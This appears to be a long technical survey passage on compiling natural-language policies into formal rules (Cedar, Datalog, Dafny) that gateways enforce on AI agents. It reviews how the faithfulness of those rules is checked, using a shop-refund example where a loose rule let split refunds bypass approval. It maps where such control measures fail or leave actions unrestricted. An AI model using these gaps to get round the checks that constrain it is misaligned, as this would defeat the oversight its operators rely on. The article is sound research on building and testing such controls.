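Yu and colleagues next tested agents with the compiled rules in force. They scored the calls that changed data against a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer. Both policies require the customer's confirmation before a change but, like the shop's "a manager's approval", leave open how much one confirmation covers.

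| Calls that violated the hand-written rules | No gateway | With gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, one confirmation per change | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline, one confirmation for all announced changes | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail, one confirmation per change | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Retail, one confirmation for all announced changes | 13.6% | 5.3% |

Enforcement helped under both readings, but the choice of reading accounts for almost half of the airline violations without a gateway.

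The violation rate could also fall because the agent gets less done. Behind the gateway, the airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353. A better measure is the share of conversations in which the agent completes the task without a violation. With one confirmation per change, this share rose from 32.4% to 47.6% for the airline and from 41.0% to 47.8% for the retailer. The retail gain almost disappears if one confirmation can cover several changes.

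These figures count only violations of clauses that are in the scoring rules. The retail rate with the gateway was originally 3.3%. An audit then found two clauses missing from the scoring rules, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. The compiled rules didn't include them either, and adding them to the scoring rules raised the rate to 6.9%.

### Blocking 89 writes out of 89

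*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes translating an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar. A model drafted the rules, and Cedar's tools checked them for syntax errors, unknown names, conflicts and conditions with no effect. A judge model compared them with the policy. The researchers also had a model copy further restrictions from another team's code. They then replayed recorded runs through the rules. In one condition, agents tried to write to a medical record in 89 of 300 runs, and the rules blocked all 89. Such a high block rate can look like strong evidence for the rules.

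A single rule that forbids all writing would get the same score. To judge whether the Cedar rules are faithful, we would need to know how many of the 89 runs really broke the policy and how many violations the rules let through. Mondl and colleagues say they measured how much of the policy the rules enforce, not how useful the agents remain. They also warn that developers may switch off protection that is too restrictive.

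The counts of how often each rule fired are another reason for caution. Two rules fired most often, 416 times each across the experiments. One requires the agent to restate who the patient is before writing, and the other requires confirmation. The benchmark that supplied the tasks tests whether agents can do the work and has no safety policy of its own. If the recorded agents never restated the patient or asked for confirmation, either rule would block every write, including a correct prescription for the right patient.

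The Cedar rules may also have let some violations through. The team that wrote the policy had hand-coded only 23 rules and found violations with them in 39.0% of runs in the same condition. The Cedar rules cover more of the policy but blocked only 30.3%. Part of the difference may come from violations in what the agents said, which Cedar can't block.

### Matching clauses with rules

The two missing retail clauses show why comparing the rules with the whole policy is useful. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in both directions for rules in Datalog, a logic language first developed to query databases. Their coverage check looks for at least one rule for every requirement, so it can reveal omitted clauses. Their entailment check, which they call "faithfulness", looks for a requirement that justifies each rule, so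 it can reveal rules the model invented.

One of their examples forbids sending information to an external recipient if untrusted input influenced the message and it carries sensitive data. In Datalog, this becomes:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule denies action a if all three conditions on the right hold, and each condition matches a part of the sentence. If the model left out `HasSecret(a)`, the requirement would still have a rule, so a simple coverage check would pass, but the rule would also block messages with nothing sensitive in them. A finer check can catch this by looking for a condition that matches each part of the sentence. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a method that samples many translations and discards those that fail a clause-by-clause coverage check.

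Coverage checks also produce false alarms. NOMOS extracted candidates from six of the eight sections in the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy. The other sections may contain rules that NOMOS missed, or only material that a gateway can't enforce, such as advice on how to talk to customers.

A solver can't decide whether an English sentence justifies a formula, so a person or a model has to make that judgment. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that "the translation itself carries no formal guarantee". The shop's rule would probably pass in both directions, because the request is one sentence with one rule, and the sentence justifies the rule if "refunds" means single refunds.

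### When several translations agree

A solver can check exactly whether several formulas translated from the same request are equivalent, but their agreement proves little if they share a misreading.

Suppose each translation is wrong 10% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, two translations are both wrong only 1% of the time, and even then they may disagree. But if half of the mistakes come from misreadings that all translations share, then all translations agree on a wrong rule for at least 5% of requests. About 5.5% of the pairs that agree are then wrong, so requiring a second translation to agree cuts the error rate by less than half.

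Requiring more translations to agree doesn't help. Among sets of ten that all agree, about 8.3% are wrong. If all the translations share a misreading, they still agree on the wrong rule, so the check can't catch it. Adding translations also creates more chances for scattered mistakes, which often break up agreement on the right rule.

People and models can also misread a policy in the same way. Under the airline policy in the NOMOS tests, basic economy flights cannot be modified, but another clause lets passengers change their cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiled rule blocked both kinds of change. In the recorded conversations, the compiled rules would have refused 228 calls, all of which the hand-written scoring rules also refused. At least four of those refusals were wrong, but the comparison couldn't reveal this because the hand-written rule contained the same mistake.

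When translations disagree, a common approach is to choose the most frequent one. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, show how this can go wrong for Amazon's cloud services. One requirement is that all methods of a service must have logging enabled. Of ten translations, four meant "if there are any methods, they all have logging", and three meant "there is at least one method, and they all have logging". The two differ only on a service with no methods, which the first allows and the second rejects. Amazon counts that as a violation, so the more frequent translation was too loose.

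Their alternative uses a solver to determine which candidates are stricter than others and arranges them in an entailment graph. The search starts with the strictest candidates and tries looser ones step by step. To compare a stricter formula u with a looser formula v, the program asks a language model whether the extra cases that v allows, v ∧ ¬u, still satisfy the original sentence. It moves to v only if the answer is yes. Only a wrong "yes" can make the rule too loose, because a wrong "no" leaves it stricter than necessary.

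Acar and Goldweber tried this on 64 requirements. All candidates were equivalent for 44 of them, so no method of choosing between candidates could have corrected a shared mistake there. An expert judged the results for the other 20.

| Method | Matched the expert | Too strict | Too loose | Rejected every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
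| Model judges each candidate separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last two methods used the same model, so the improvement came from asking about the difference between two candidates instead of asking whether a whole formula was right.

If every candidate misses the intended meaning, the graph can't supply it. In a larger test with 152 disputed statements, Acar and Goldweber found by hand ten for which every candidate was too loose, and they counted these as cases where the system should decline to answer. The program didn't check its starting points, so it could return one of the loose candidates anyway. They found three more cases in which the model had wrongly accepted a looser rule. Claude Opus 4.6 had generated the candidates, answered the questions and flagged the cases for review, so misreadings shared across these steps may have gone unnoticed.

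Producing the second translation without a language model can reduce shared errors. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a system that derives the possible readings of a sentence from fixed linguistic rules, then uses a solver to compare them with the model's formula. This should catch a model's systematic mistakes. But "refunds over $100" can mean individual refunds in ordinary English, so the comparison would probably not expose the shop's problem.

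An entailment graph would at least lead to the right question if one candidate rule added up the refunds on an order. That candidate is stricter than the shop's rule, and the extra cases it forbids include a second $60 refund without approval. The program would prompt the model to judge whether paying that refund still complies with "Refunds over $100 need a manager's approval". The owner would say no, but a model that applied the sentence to each refund separately would answer yes, and the search would move on to the rule that lost the shop $120.

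## Reading the specification back in plain language

A solver can compare two formulas exactly, but the shop's owner can't read formulas. Back-translation turns the formula into English again so that the owner, or a judge model, can compare it with the request. For the shop's rule, it works like this:

1. A model translates "Refunds over $100 need a manager's approval" into `amount ≤ 100 or approved(order)`.
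2. A writer describes the formula in plain language, for example: "The agent may pay a refund of up to $100, or any refund on an approved order."
3. Someone compares this paraphrase with the request. If they differ in meaning, either the translation or the paraphrase is wrong.

Another language model or a program with fixed rules can write the paraphrase. A model writes more fluently, but it can invent or omit details, and it may or may not be given the request first. The person who made the request or a judge model can do the comparison. A solver can also do it if a model first translates the paraphrase into a second formula.

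### A paraphrase written blind

In the simplest machine check, the judge model sees the request and the specification together, with no paraphrase. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *claimcheck* that this biases the judge towards agreement, because if the request is to sort a list, the judge looks for sorting in the specification and tends to find it. But the specification might require only that the output be in increasing order, and a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that.

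The tool claimcheck splits the check between two models. One describes the specification without access to the request, and the other compares that description with the request without access to the specification.

In one example, the request is to remove the front element from an array `a` and return the result as `c`. The Dafny contract guarantees this:

`a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

A Dafny slice includes its first index and excludes its second, so this contract removes the last element. The correct slice is `a[1..]`. A reader who expects the contract to remove the first element could easily miss the mistake, but the first model, without that expectation, wrote that `c` contains "all elements except the last one". The second model then had two plainly contradictory English sentences to compare, and it rejected the contract.

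To measure the benefit, the researchers assembled 3,234 pairs, each containing a request and a specification in Dafny, Lean or one of two other theorem provers, Isabelle and Rocq. They started with correct pairs and introduced errors into many of the specifications, for instance by negating a theorem or changing a number. A judge could score well on such a test just by noticing which specifications looked edited, so the researchers added 1,029 controls, which are specifications rewritten without changing their meaning. For example, one contract for swapping two integers has two guarantees, and its control joins them with "and". For Dafny and Lean, software proved each control equivalent to its original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used only rewrites that are valid for every statement, such as adding a double negation.

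Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful specifications that the judge accepts and the percentage of unfaithful ones that it rejects, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50. The hints list harmless rewrites and the kinds of mismatch to look for.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
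| The same, with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The judge in claimcheck has the same hints, so the fair comparison is with the second row. The gain there is 4.2 to 6.0 points, mostly from fewer false alarms. In Lean, the judge went from accepting about 70% of faithful statements to 87%, but it also went from missing 4.1% of unfaithful ones to 11.6%. A mathematician might welcome that trade, though a team worried about loose rules might not. In Dafny, both rates improved.

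The share of unfaithful specifications that the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points when the first model saw the request, presumably because its descriptions echoed the request. Showing the judge the formal text as well as the description also lowered the score, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

### Stronger judges and real mistakes

How much the paraphrase helps depends on the judge. The judge in the table is Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers repeated the test with three others, using the variant in which the judge also sees the formal text. On Lean, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 55.2 in a single call with hints and 82.2 with the paraphrase. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, scored 95.6 and 95.2, and its scores for the two methods were also within a point of each other on the other languages.

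Gemini with hints and a single call beat the full version of claimcheck with Sonnet in all four languages. Choosing a better judge therefore helped more than adding a paraphrase. The researchers didn't run Gemini in the better variant, where the judge sees only English, so a paraphrase might still help it. An owner who can't read Lean or Cedar needs the paraphrase however good the judge models become.

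The planted errors are another reason for caution. In Isabelle, 92% of the unfaithful statements are the negation of the correct one, and in Rocq 83% are. Amster and colleagues call this the easiest defect in their benchmark to catch. Results are less favourable in tests on mistakes that models made themselves. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* compares several methods on machine-written conditions for Java programs, scoring each method by how reliably it ranks a correct condition above a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

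| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the request and the formal text | 0.622 |
| Judge compares the paraphrase with the request | 0.610 |
| Judge compares them clause by clause | 0.618 |
| The same, with the program's documentation | 0.659 |

The paraphrase alone gave no improvement here. The clause-by-clause comparison did better only when the judge could also read the documentation, and even then its score was not much better than guessing. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier test on machine-written Lean statements in which the direct judge clearly did better than the paraphrase.

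### Translating the paraphrase again

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) replaces the judge with a solver. A model translates a request x into a formula y. A separate call turns y into a paraphrase x′, and a third call translates x′ into a second formula y′. The solver then checks whether y and y′ are equivalent. If they are not, a model identifies the first step that went wrong, and the system repairs that step and repeats the later ones, up to three times.

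They tried this on 227 rules from Texas statutes, 150 about traffic and 77 about hunting, fishing and wildlife.

| Rules | Model | Formulas agree at first | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step and almost always picked the first translation. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, agreement rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

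These are rates of agreement between two formulas, so they don't show how many formulas are faithful. To find out, one of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had a detail wrong. The formulas that passed were faithful more often, but with so few rules the difference could easily be chance. Most of the failures were false alarms. A separate language model compared each paraphrase with its statute. It judged the two unrelated or contradictory about 1.5 to 2.5 times as often when the formulas disagreed as when they agreed, but it also did so for about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed.

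A basic weakness of the method is the fixed-point problem, in which the two formulas agree but are both wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues give an example in which the first translation drops a condition. The paraphrase describes the formula without that condition, so the second translation omits it too, and the solver confirms that the formulas are equivalent.

After the first translation, the check makes no further use of the user's request, x. If the paraphrase describes the formula y correctly and the second translation is also correct, y′ must be equivalent to y, so y passes even if it isn't what the user asked for. The check catches a bad first translation only if the paraphrase or the second translation changes its meaning. This may happen fairly often, because a rule that is hard to translate once is probably hard to translate twice.

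The repairs are open to the same objection. On the traffic rules, Claude traced only a quarter of the disagreements to the first translation. In the other cases, the system changed the paraphrase or the second formula and left y, the formula that a gateway would enforce, as it was. Much of the rise from 44.7% to 85.3% therefore came from improving the check's own later steps.

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many wrong specifications survive a round trip. They used two small models on two sets of programming problems, one basic and one from competitions, and judged each specification by running tests. At least one specification passed the round trip for 64.6% of the basic problems, but the models had produced a correct one for only 39.2%. For the competition problems, the figures were 52.0% and 13.0%. So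 for at least three-quarters of the competition problems where any specification passed, all the specifications that passed were wrong.

Their own method is meant to make the second translation more independent. For each problem, a program builds two small formal languages out of fragments of the model's first attempts, so that the same formula has a different structure in each. The model writes the specification in both languages, and the method accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On the competition problems, when both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 5.7% of the time, compared with 10.1% for two versions in one ordinary language. On the basic problems, the rate fell less, from 25.2% to 21.9%. The method also accepted specifications for far fewer problems, 29.8% of the basic problems and 8.8% of the competition problems.

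One disagreement between specifications in the two languages revealed an ambiguous request. The request was to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word, but it didn't cover an empty word. In one language, all ten specifications required "true" for an empty word, while in the other, eight of ten required "false". Asking the model ten times in either language alone would have suggested the request was clear.

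### Access rules with a fixed template

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) applies back-translation to access rules, which are closer to the shop's problem. Next Generation Access Control, or NGAC, is a US standard for storing a policy as a graph of users, resources and permissions. In the paper's system, NGAC-IR, a language model fills in a form for each sentence, recording who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A program that doesn't use a language model then compiles the forms into a policy. A template turns each rule back into an English sentence, and a judge model checks whether the original sentence states that rule.

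The evaluation covered 714 sentences from the requirements of a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system. The output was faithful for 95.7% of them and had errors for the other 31. The faithful outputs include some with small faults, such as a name that is slightly too general. Only 77.0% of all outputs had no faults.

The check sent 75 of the 714 sentences (10.5%) to a person, including 26 of the 31 with real errors. Of the other 49 it sent, 24 had small faults and 25 were correct. Reading these 75 would be much less tedious for a reviewer than reading all 714, and about a third of them would contain a real error.

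Paraphrasing explains only part of the check's success. In 18 of the 31 errors, the model had recorded a permission only as a fact about where something belongs. For example, it recorded that a system contains a list, but not that a doctor may view it. Such an error leaves no rule to paraphrase. The check found 17 of these 18, mainly with simple programs that look for words such as "may" and "must" in sentences whose formal version contains no permission or duty. It found nine of the other 13 errors.

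It missed three of the four cases in which the model had dropped a condition. Suppose a policy allows students to register until Friday, and the rule omits the deadline. The paraphrase "Students may register" repeats part of the original sentence, so a judge that looks for the rule in the sentence will find it. Checking whether the rule covers each clause of the policy would be more likely to reveal the missing deadline. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but losing a condition makes a permission too loose.

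The researchers also planted 650 errors in correct policies, and the judge caught 94.6% of them. Most of the planted errors were easier to notice than real ones, because the wrong names shared no words with the right ones. The real errors the judge missed stayed close to the wording of the sentence. Adding a judge from another model family didn't help much, since the two judges together still missed four of the 31 real errors.

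### Paraphrase by fixed rules

A template like the one in NGAC-IR can't make a sentence sound better by adding a condition that isn't in the formula. It also always turns the same formula into the same sentence, so an expert can check the template once, and correcting a bad phrase in it corrects every sentence that uses the phrase.

*Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes Informath, a much larger system of this kind for mathematics, which converts statements in the provers Lean, Rocq and Agda into English, French, German and Swedish. One of its English texts ends, "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b", which a mathematician could have written. Fixed rules can cover a whole formal language because its grammar is exact, but nobody has written complete rules for translating natural language into a formal one.

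Critics object that such systems produce stiff prose, take a lot of work to build and need new rules for every formal language. Ranta answers the objection about work with a ready-made library of grammar for about 40 human languages, and the objection about new rules by first converting each formal language into a common one. Ranta treats fluency as an open research problem.

*LLM-based framework to support the construction of valid formal models* (Guta and Kusper, 2025) describes a Hungarian prototype in which a language model turned the written requirements for a web shop into diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design. The prototype then used fixed rules to describe the diagrams in English, so that the author of each requirement could compare the description with what they had written.

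One requirement was to recalculate the totals in a shopping cart, including tax and shipping. The description listed six of the cart's data fields and "3 more". One of those three was the shipping total, which the author would particularly want to check. It also named an operation for recalculating totals without specifying what the operation adds up. The tool gave the same description for the next requirement, to check the stock whenever the cart changes.

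Guta and Kusper conclude that mechanical paraphrase isn't enough, even when it reads well, and that their tool isn't ready for practical use. The description was accurate, but it listed the parts of a design, while the requirement was about what the shop should do. An access rule is better suited to paraphrase by fixed rules, because it is already structured roughly like a sentence: somebody may do something under some condition.

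### When the paraphrase repeats the ambiguity

Suppose a model or a template describes the shop's rule as "A refund over $100 needs approval." This is a fair description of `amount ≤ 100 or approved(order)`. But it is also almost identical to the owner's own sentence, so the owner, who means the limit to apply to whole orders, will read it that way again and approve it.

None of the methods above would reliably prevent this. A blind writer can't copy the request but could still repeat its wording, because the same short English phrase can describe a limit on one payment or a limit on a total. A judge model would then find that the sentences match. In a round trip, the second translation would probably test `amount` again, and the solver would report that the two formulas are equivalent.

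The Java study contains a real case of this repeated ambiguity. The request describes inserting an element into a list, after which the value at that position "will be the inserted element". One machine-written condition crashes if the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no object", because its equality test can't handle null. The paraphrase ended with "equals the inserted element", which in English describes both this test and the one that doesn't crash. The judge gave the paraphrase a perfect score of 1.0.

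Another condition in the same example required the position to be "less than" the size of the list, which rules out insertion at the end. The judge detected this error and gave the condition a score of 0.525. The mistake was visible because English, like Java, distinguishes "less than" from "at most".

Omitted details can be just as hard to notice. Habib and colleagues mention the sentence "patients can view their upcoming appointments", for which the reference policy names the resource only as "appointment". A paraphrase such as "Patients can view their appointments" sounds right, but it would also include past appointments. The researchers found that 18 of the 714 reference labels were broader than their sentences in this way.

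An accurate paraphrase can therefore still mislead the user. To be useful, it has to rule out the meaning that the user might have in mind but the formula doesn't have.

### Wording that exposes the choice

For a rule with a limit, the paraphrase should name what the rule counts, over what period it counts, and what it leaves unrestricted. The shop's rule might come out like this:

| What the owner needs to know | Wording that hides it | Wording that exposes it |
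|---|---|---|
| What the rule counts | "a refund over $100" | "The rule compares each payment with $100 separately." |
| Over what period | Nothing | "Earlier refunds don't count, even on the same order and the same day." |
| What one approval covers | "needs approval" | "Once a manager approves an order, the agent may pay any number of refunds on it, of any size." |
| What is unrestricted | Nothing | "Without approval, the agent may make any number of payments of up to $100, with no limit on their total." |

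The owner doesn't need to know any logic to object to the second and fourth sentences. Another sentence could add that the rule doesn't compare a refund with the price the customer paid, so the agent could refund $100 on a $20 order. None of the twelve candidate rules would have prevented that. Listing what a rule leaves unrestricted can therefore reveal an omission shared by every candidate, which comparing the candidates cannot do.

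A rule restricts only a few things, so the list of what it leaves unrestricted needs a limit. Good sources for the list are the points on which the candidates differ and the information that the shop has but the rule doesn't use, such as the customer's name, the date, the price paid and earlier refunds. A program can list the refund tool's unused inputs without understanding the request.

Fixed rules can add some of this wording automatically. Plain Cedar evaluates each call separately, so a template can add "in this one call; earlier calls don't count" after every limit on an amount. For a Dogwood rule that adds up earlier payments, the template can add "in this session only", which would warn the shop about the customer who comes back in a new conversation.

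The owner should read this version. The request doesn't mention earlier refunds, so a judge model that has only the request can't tell whether the extra sentences are right, and has no good basis for accepting or rejecting the paraphrase. The clause-by-clause check in the Java study would count the added sentences against the formula, since it penalises any information that the request doesn't contain. Amrollahi and colleagues noticed a similar effect with the Texas statutes, where their comparison model tended to treat a wordier paraphrase as a stricter rule even when the formula was faithful.

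None of these studies tested whether explicit wording helps owners find mistakes. Explicit wording also turns one short sentence into four or five, so a reader may start to skim. The 88-rule medical policy that Mondl and colleagues translated would take around 400 sentences. It would make sense to use explicit wording only for rules where a loose reading could cost money or do harm, and to give the rest a sentence each.

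## Test cases and examples that tell readings apart

A concrete case can reveal a misreading that is easy to miss in a plain-language paraphrase. Suppose the agent refunded $60 on an order last week, the customer now wants another $60 back on the same order, and no manager has approved either refund. The owner can decide, without reading any logic, whether the agent should pay, and software can compute what the rule would do. If the two answers differ, the owner knows the rule is wrong before the shop loses any money.

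### Scoring a rule on known cases

A test case for an access rule is a situation paired with the user's verdict, allow or block. A specification is sound on a set of cases if it allows every case the user allows, and too strict if it doesn't. Its completeness is the share of the cases blocked by the user that it also blocks. If that share is below 100%, the specification is too loose.

| Case | Owner's verdict | The shop's rule |
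|---|---|---|
| $60, no earlier refunds, no approval | Allow | Allows |
| $120, no earlier refunds, no approval | Block | Blocks |
| $120, approved by a manager | Allow | Allows |
| $60, a week after another $60 on the same order, no approval | Block | Allows |

The rule is sound on these cases, but its completeness is 50%. Without the last row, completeness would be 100%, so a high score is weak evidence unless the cases include ones that would expose what the rule misses.

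*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) applies the same two measures to Dafny contracts. Each test pairs an input with a correct output, and a contract is sound if it accepts every pair. A program measures completeness by generating up to five wrong outputs for each test, for instance by changing a number or dropping an item from a list, and counting how many the contract rejects.

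A computer can't run many of these contracts directly, because they contain statements such as "for every x". The tool therefore writes a small Dafny program that sets the inputs and the output to the test's values, and Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the contract holds for those values. This method, called symbolic testing, doesn't need a finished program, so it can find a bad contract before anyone writes code to satisfy it.

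If the verifier can't prove that a wrong output satisfies the contract, the tool counts the output as rejected. A proof might still exist that the verifier didn't find, but Lahiri argues that the failure is good evidence that the contract rules out the output, because the verifier had already completed a nearly identical proof for the correct output.

### A "strong" contract that accepts an empty list

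One of the contracts is for a method that finds the elements two arrays have in common. GPT-4 wrote it, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong", their highest grade. It makes two guarantees:

- If x is in the result, then x is in both arrays.
- No value appears twice in the result.

For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5]. The contract accepts this and rejects the wrong result [6], which is in only one of the arrays. But it also accepts [4] and [5] alone. Its completeness score was 0.6. An empty list has no element that could break either guarantee, so a program that always returns one would pass verification.

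The first guarantee is faulty because it requires everything in the result to be a common element but doesn't require every common element to be in the result. Changing "if" to "if and only if" (`==>` to `<==>` in Dafny) adds the missing requirement, so the empty list then fails whenever the arrays share an element.

Lahiri found at least two more contracts labeled "strong" that were too loose. One was for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a million would be an acceptable answer for the list 1, 2, 3.

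A few other "strong" contracts failed the soundness test because the tests were wrong. For example, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. When a test fails, the test and the specification disagree, and a person still has to work out which is wrong.

The scores agreed with the reviewers' labels for most of the contracts, though the tool could check only 64 of the 153. The verifier couldn't handle some of the others. To confirm that 97 is prime, for instance, it has to check every smaller number that might divide 97.

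Small random changes to an output may also not resemble real mistakes. For example, changing the amount in a test with one payment will never reproduce the shop's problem, which appears only when there is an earlier payment. Lahiri accepts in the later article that a good completeness test needs the kinds of errors that people and AI make. The article also reports that machine-written contracts caught one in eight real bugs from a collection of large Java projects.

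The corrected contract may still not be what the user wanted. For the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, it requires the result 2, but someone comparing a delivery with an order might want 2, 2. Testing cannot settle this until the user has said which result is right in such a case.

### Finding the case that divides the candidates

A distinguishing example is a case that some candidates allow and others block. It can be used to choose between candidates like this:

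1. A model generates several candidates for the request.
2. A solver searches for a case on which they differ. For two rules u and v, it looks for one that satisfies (u ∧ ¬v) ∨ (¬u ∧ v). If no such case exists, the rules are equivalent and there is nothing to ask.
3. The user decides whether the system should allow or block the case.
4. The software discards every candidate that gives the other answer, then looks for the next case.

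In Acar and Goldweber's entailment graph, the solver may also look for differences, but a language model judges the extra cases, whereas here the person who knows the intent judges them.

Comparing candidates two at a time could take 11 questions for the twelve readings of the refund request, since each answer might remove only one. A question that splits the field in half does much better. Three yes-or-no answers can separate at most 2³ = 8 candidates and four can separate 16, so the best possible maximum for twelve is four questions. These four achieve it, using the candidate numbers from the earlier table:

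| Should the agent pay this refund? | Candidates that allow it | Candidates that block it |
|---|---|---|
| $60, a week after another $60 on the same order, with no approval | 1–4 and 9–12 | 5–8 |
| Exactly $100, the only refund that day, with no approval | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12 |
| $150, after a manager approved an earlier $150 refund on the same order | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 |
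| $60, on the same day as $60 on the customer's other order, with no approval | 1–8 | 9–12 |

An owner who means whole orders will block the refund in the top row. That answer rules out eight candidates, including the one that lost the shop $120, and leaves four. The questions about exactly $100 and about the earlier approval then narrow those four to one, so this owner answers only three questions. An owner who allows the top refund has to answer all four.

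The words "a week after" matter because, if both refunds were on the same day, the candidates that add up a customer's refunds for the day would block the second one too. The owner's answer of "block" would then leave eight candidates instead of four. A case has to specify every detail the candidates depend on.

A question about a common, costly case can be a better place to start than the one that splits the readings most evenly. TiCoder, a tool that uses test cases to choose between machine-written programs, ranks each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by that of the larger. The $100 question would score 1 and the split refund only 0.5. But a shop may go years without refunding exactly $100, while it could lose money on split refunds every week. Asking about the split refund first still takes at most four questions, and an owner who stops after one answer will have prevented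 the expensive mistake.

### When the user answers wrongly

If each answer has a 90% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, all four are right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Any wrong answer discards the rule the user wanted, and later questions can't bring it back.

Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of getting one question right to 97.2%, and of getting all four right to 89%. This takes up to 12 answers, or about nine on average if the software moves on as soon as two answers to a question match.

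Repeating a question corrects slips, but an owner who has misunderstood the case will misunderstand it again. A different case that separates the same candidates is more useful. After the two $60 refunds, the software could ask about a third refund of $40 on an order that has already had two. If the owner blocks one and allows the other, a short conversation about the difference will probably be more informative than a third question.

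### Fifteen programmers and five programs

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the assistant TiCoder with 15 programmers, nine of them from academia. In each of three tasks, participants had to say which of five programs, if any, was correct. The programs came from GPT-3.5 or a benchmark, and participants used a different version of the assistant for each task.

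| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| First asks whether two tests should pass or fail | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| First asks for the correct output in two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not, and neither were the differences in time.

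One task shows why supplying the output was harder. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 correctly accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3, apparently forgetting that the count started from 0.

This doesn't mean a tool should always show an answer. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that participants might also have accepted 3 if the tool had suggested it. In another task, though, both tests showed a wrong answer and everyone who judged them noticed. In the shop example, asking "Should the agent pay?" avoids the problem because it doesn't suggest an answer.

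The improvement probably depends on having good tests. The researchers chose tests that would rule out one or two of the five programs if the participant answered correctly, and a model won't always produce such tests by itself. The participants were also choosing between programs, which they could run. A shop owner choosing between access rules has less technical skill than the participants but knows much more about what the answer should be.

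### From twelve candidates to thousands

Long requirements can have far more readings than the refund request. In *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models and Model Checkers*, Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) used GPT-4 to translate the rules for one component of an Arm bus protocol, which governs how parts of a chip exchange data. The text has 643 words, and the model's output could be combined into over 100,000 different specifications.

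The SynthTL tool divides the text into a tree of short phrases so that the reviewer doesn't have to read whole specifications. If each of N phrases has k possible translations, there are k^N combinations but only kN translations to read. For this component, the reviewer inspected 117 items, which were on average about 3% as long as the full formula.

SynthTL chooses between the translations that survive this review by searching for a combination that the chip's design satisfies, not by using distinguishing examples. This is efficient, but if the design has a bug and one plausible reading permits it, the search will choose that reading. The shop would have the same problem if it chose the reading that best fitted its agent's past refunds, since the two $60 payments would count in favour of the rule that allowed them.

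Its successor, ARTEMIS, asks the user about short histories of a system's behaviour. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A model first translates each phrase into a restricted form of English, which fixed rules can turn into temporal logic. The software then searches for histories that divide the candidate translations of that phrase as evenly as possible.

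One of the paper's requirements comes from an aircraft autopilot, which "shall latch an autopilot pullup" when a sensor exceeds its limits. The phrase has nine candidate readings, including a pullup immediately, at the next step, or eventually. In the example, three yes-or-no answers identify "at the next step". Three such answers allow only eight combinations, so at least one of the nine candidates must need a fourth question. Each history shows only whether the pullup is on at each step, because the user doesn't need the rest of the aircraft's state to judge this phrase.

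The researchers tested ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements for systems such as medical ventilators and robots. Experts had listed the plausible readings of each, and one ventilator requirement had 64. In ten attempts, the translation step produced at least one plausible reading 1.57 times as often as the best alternative with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. These gains come from translating into restricted English, before the user answers anything.

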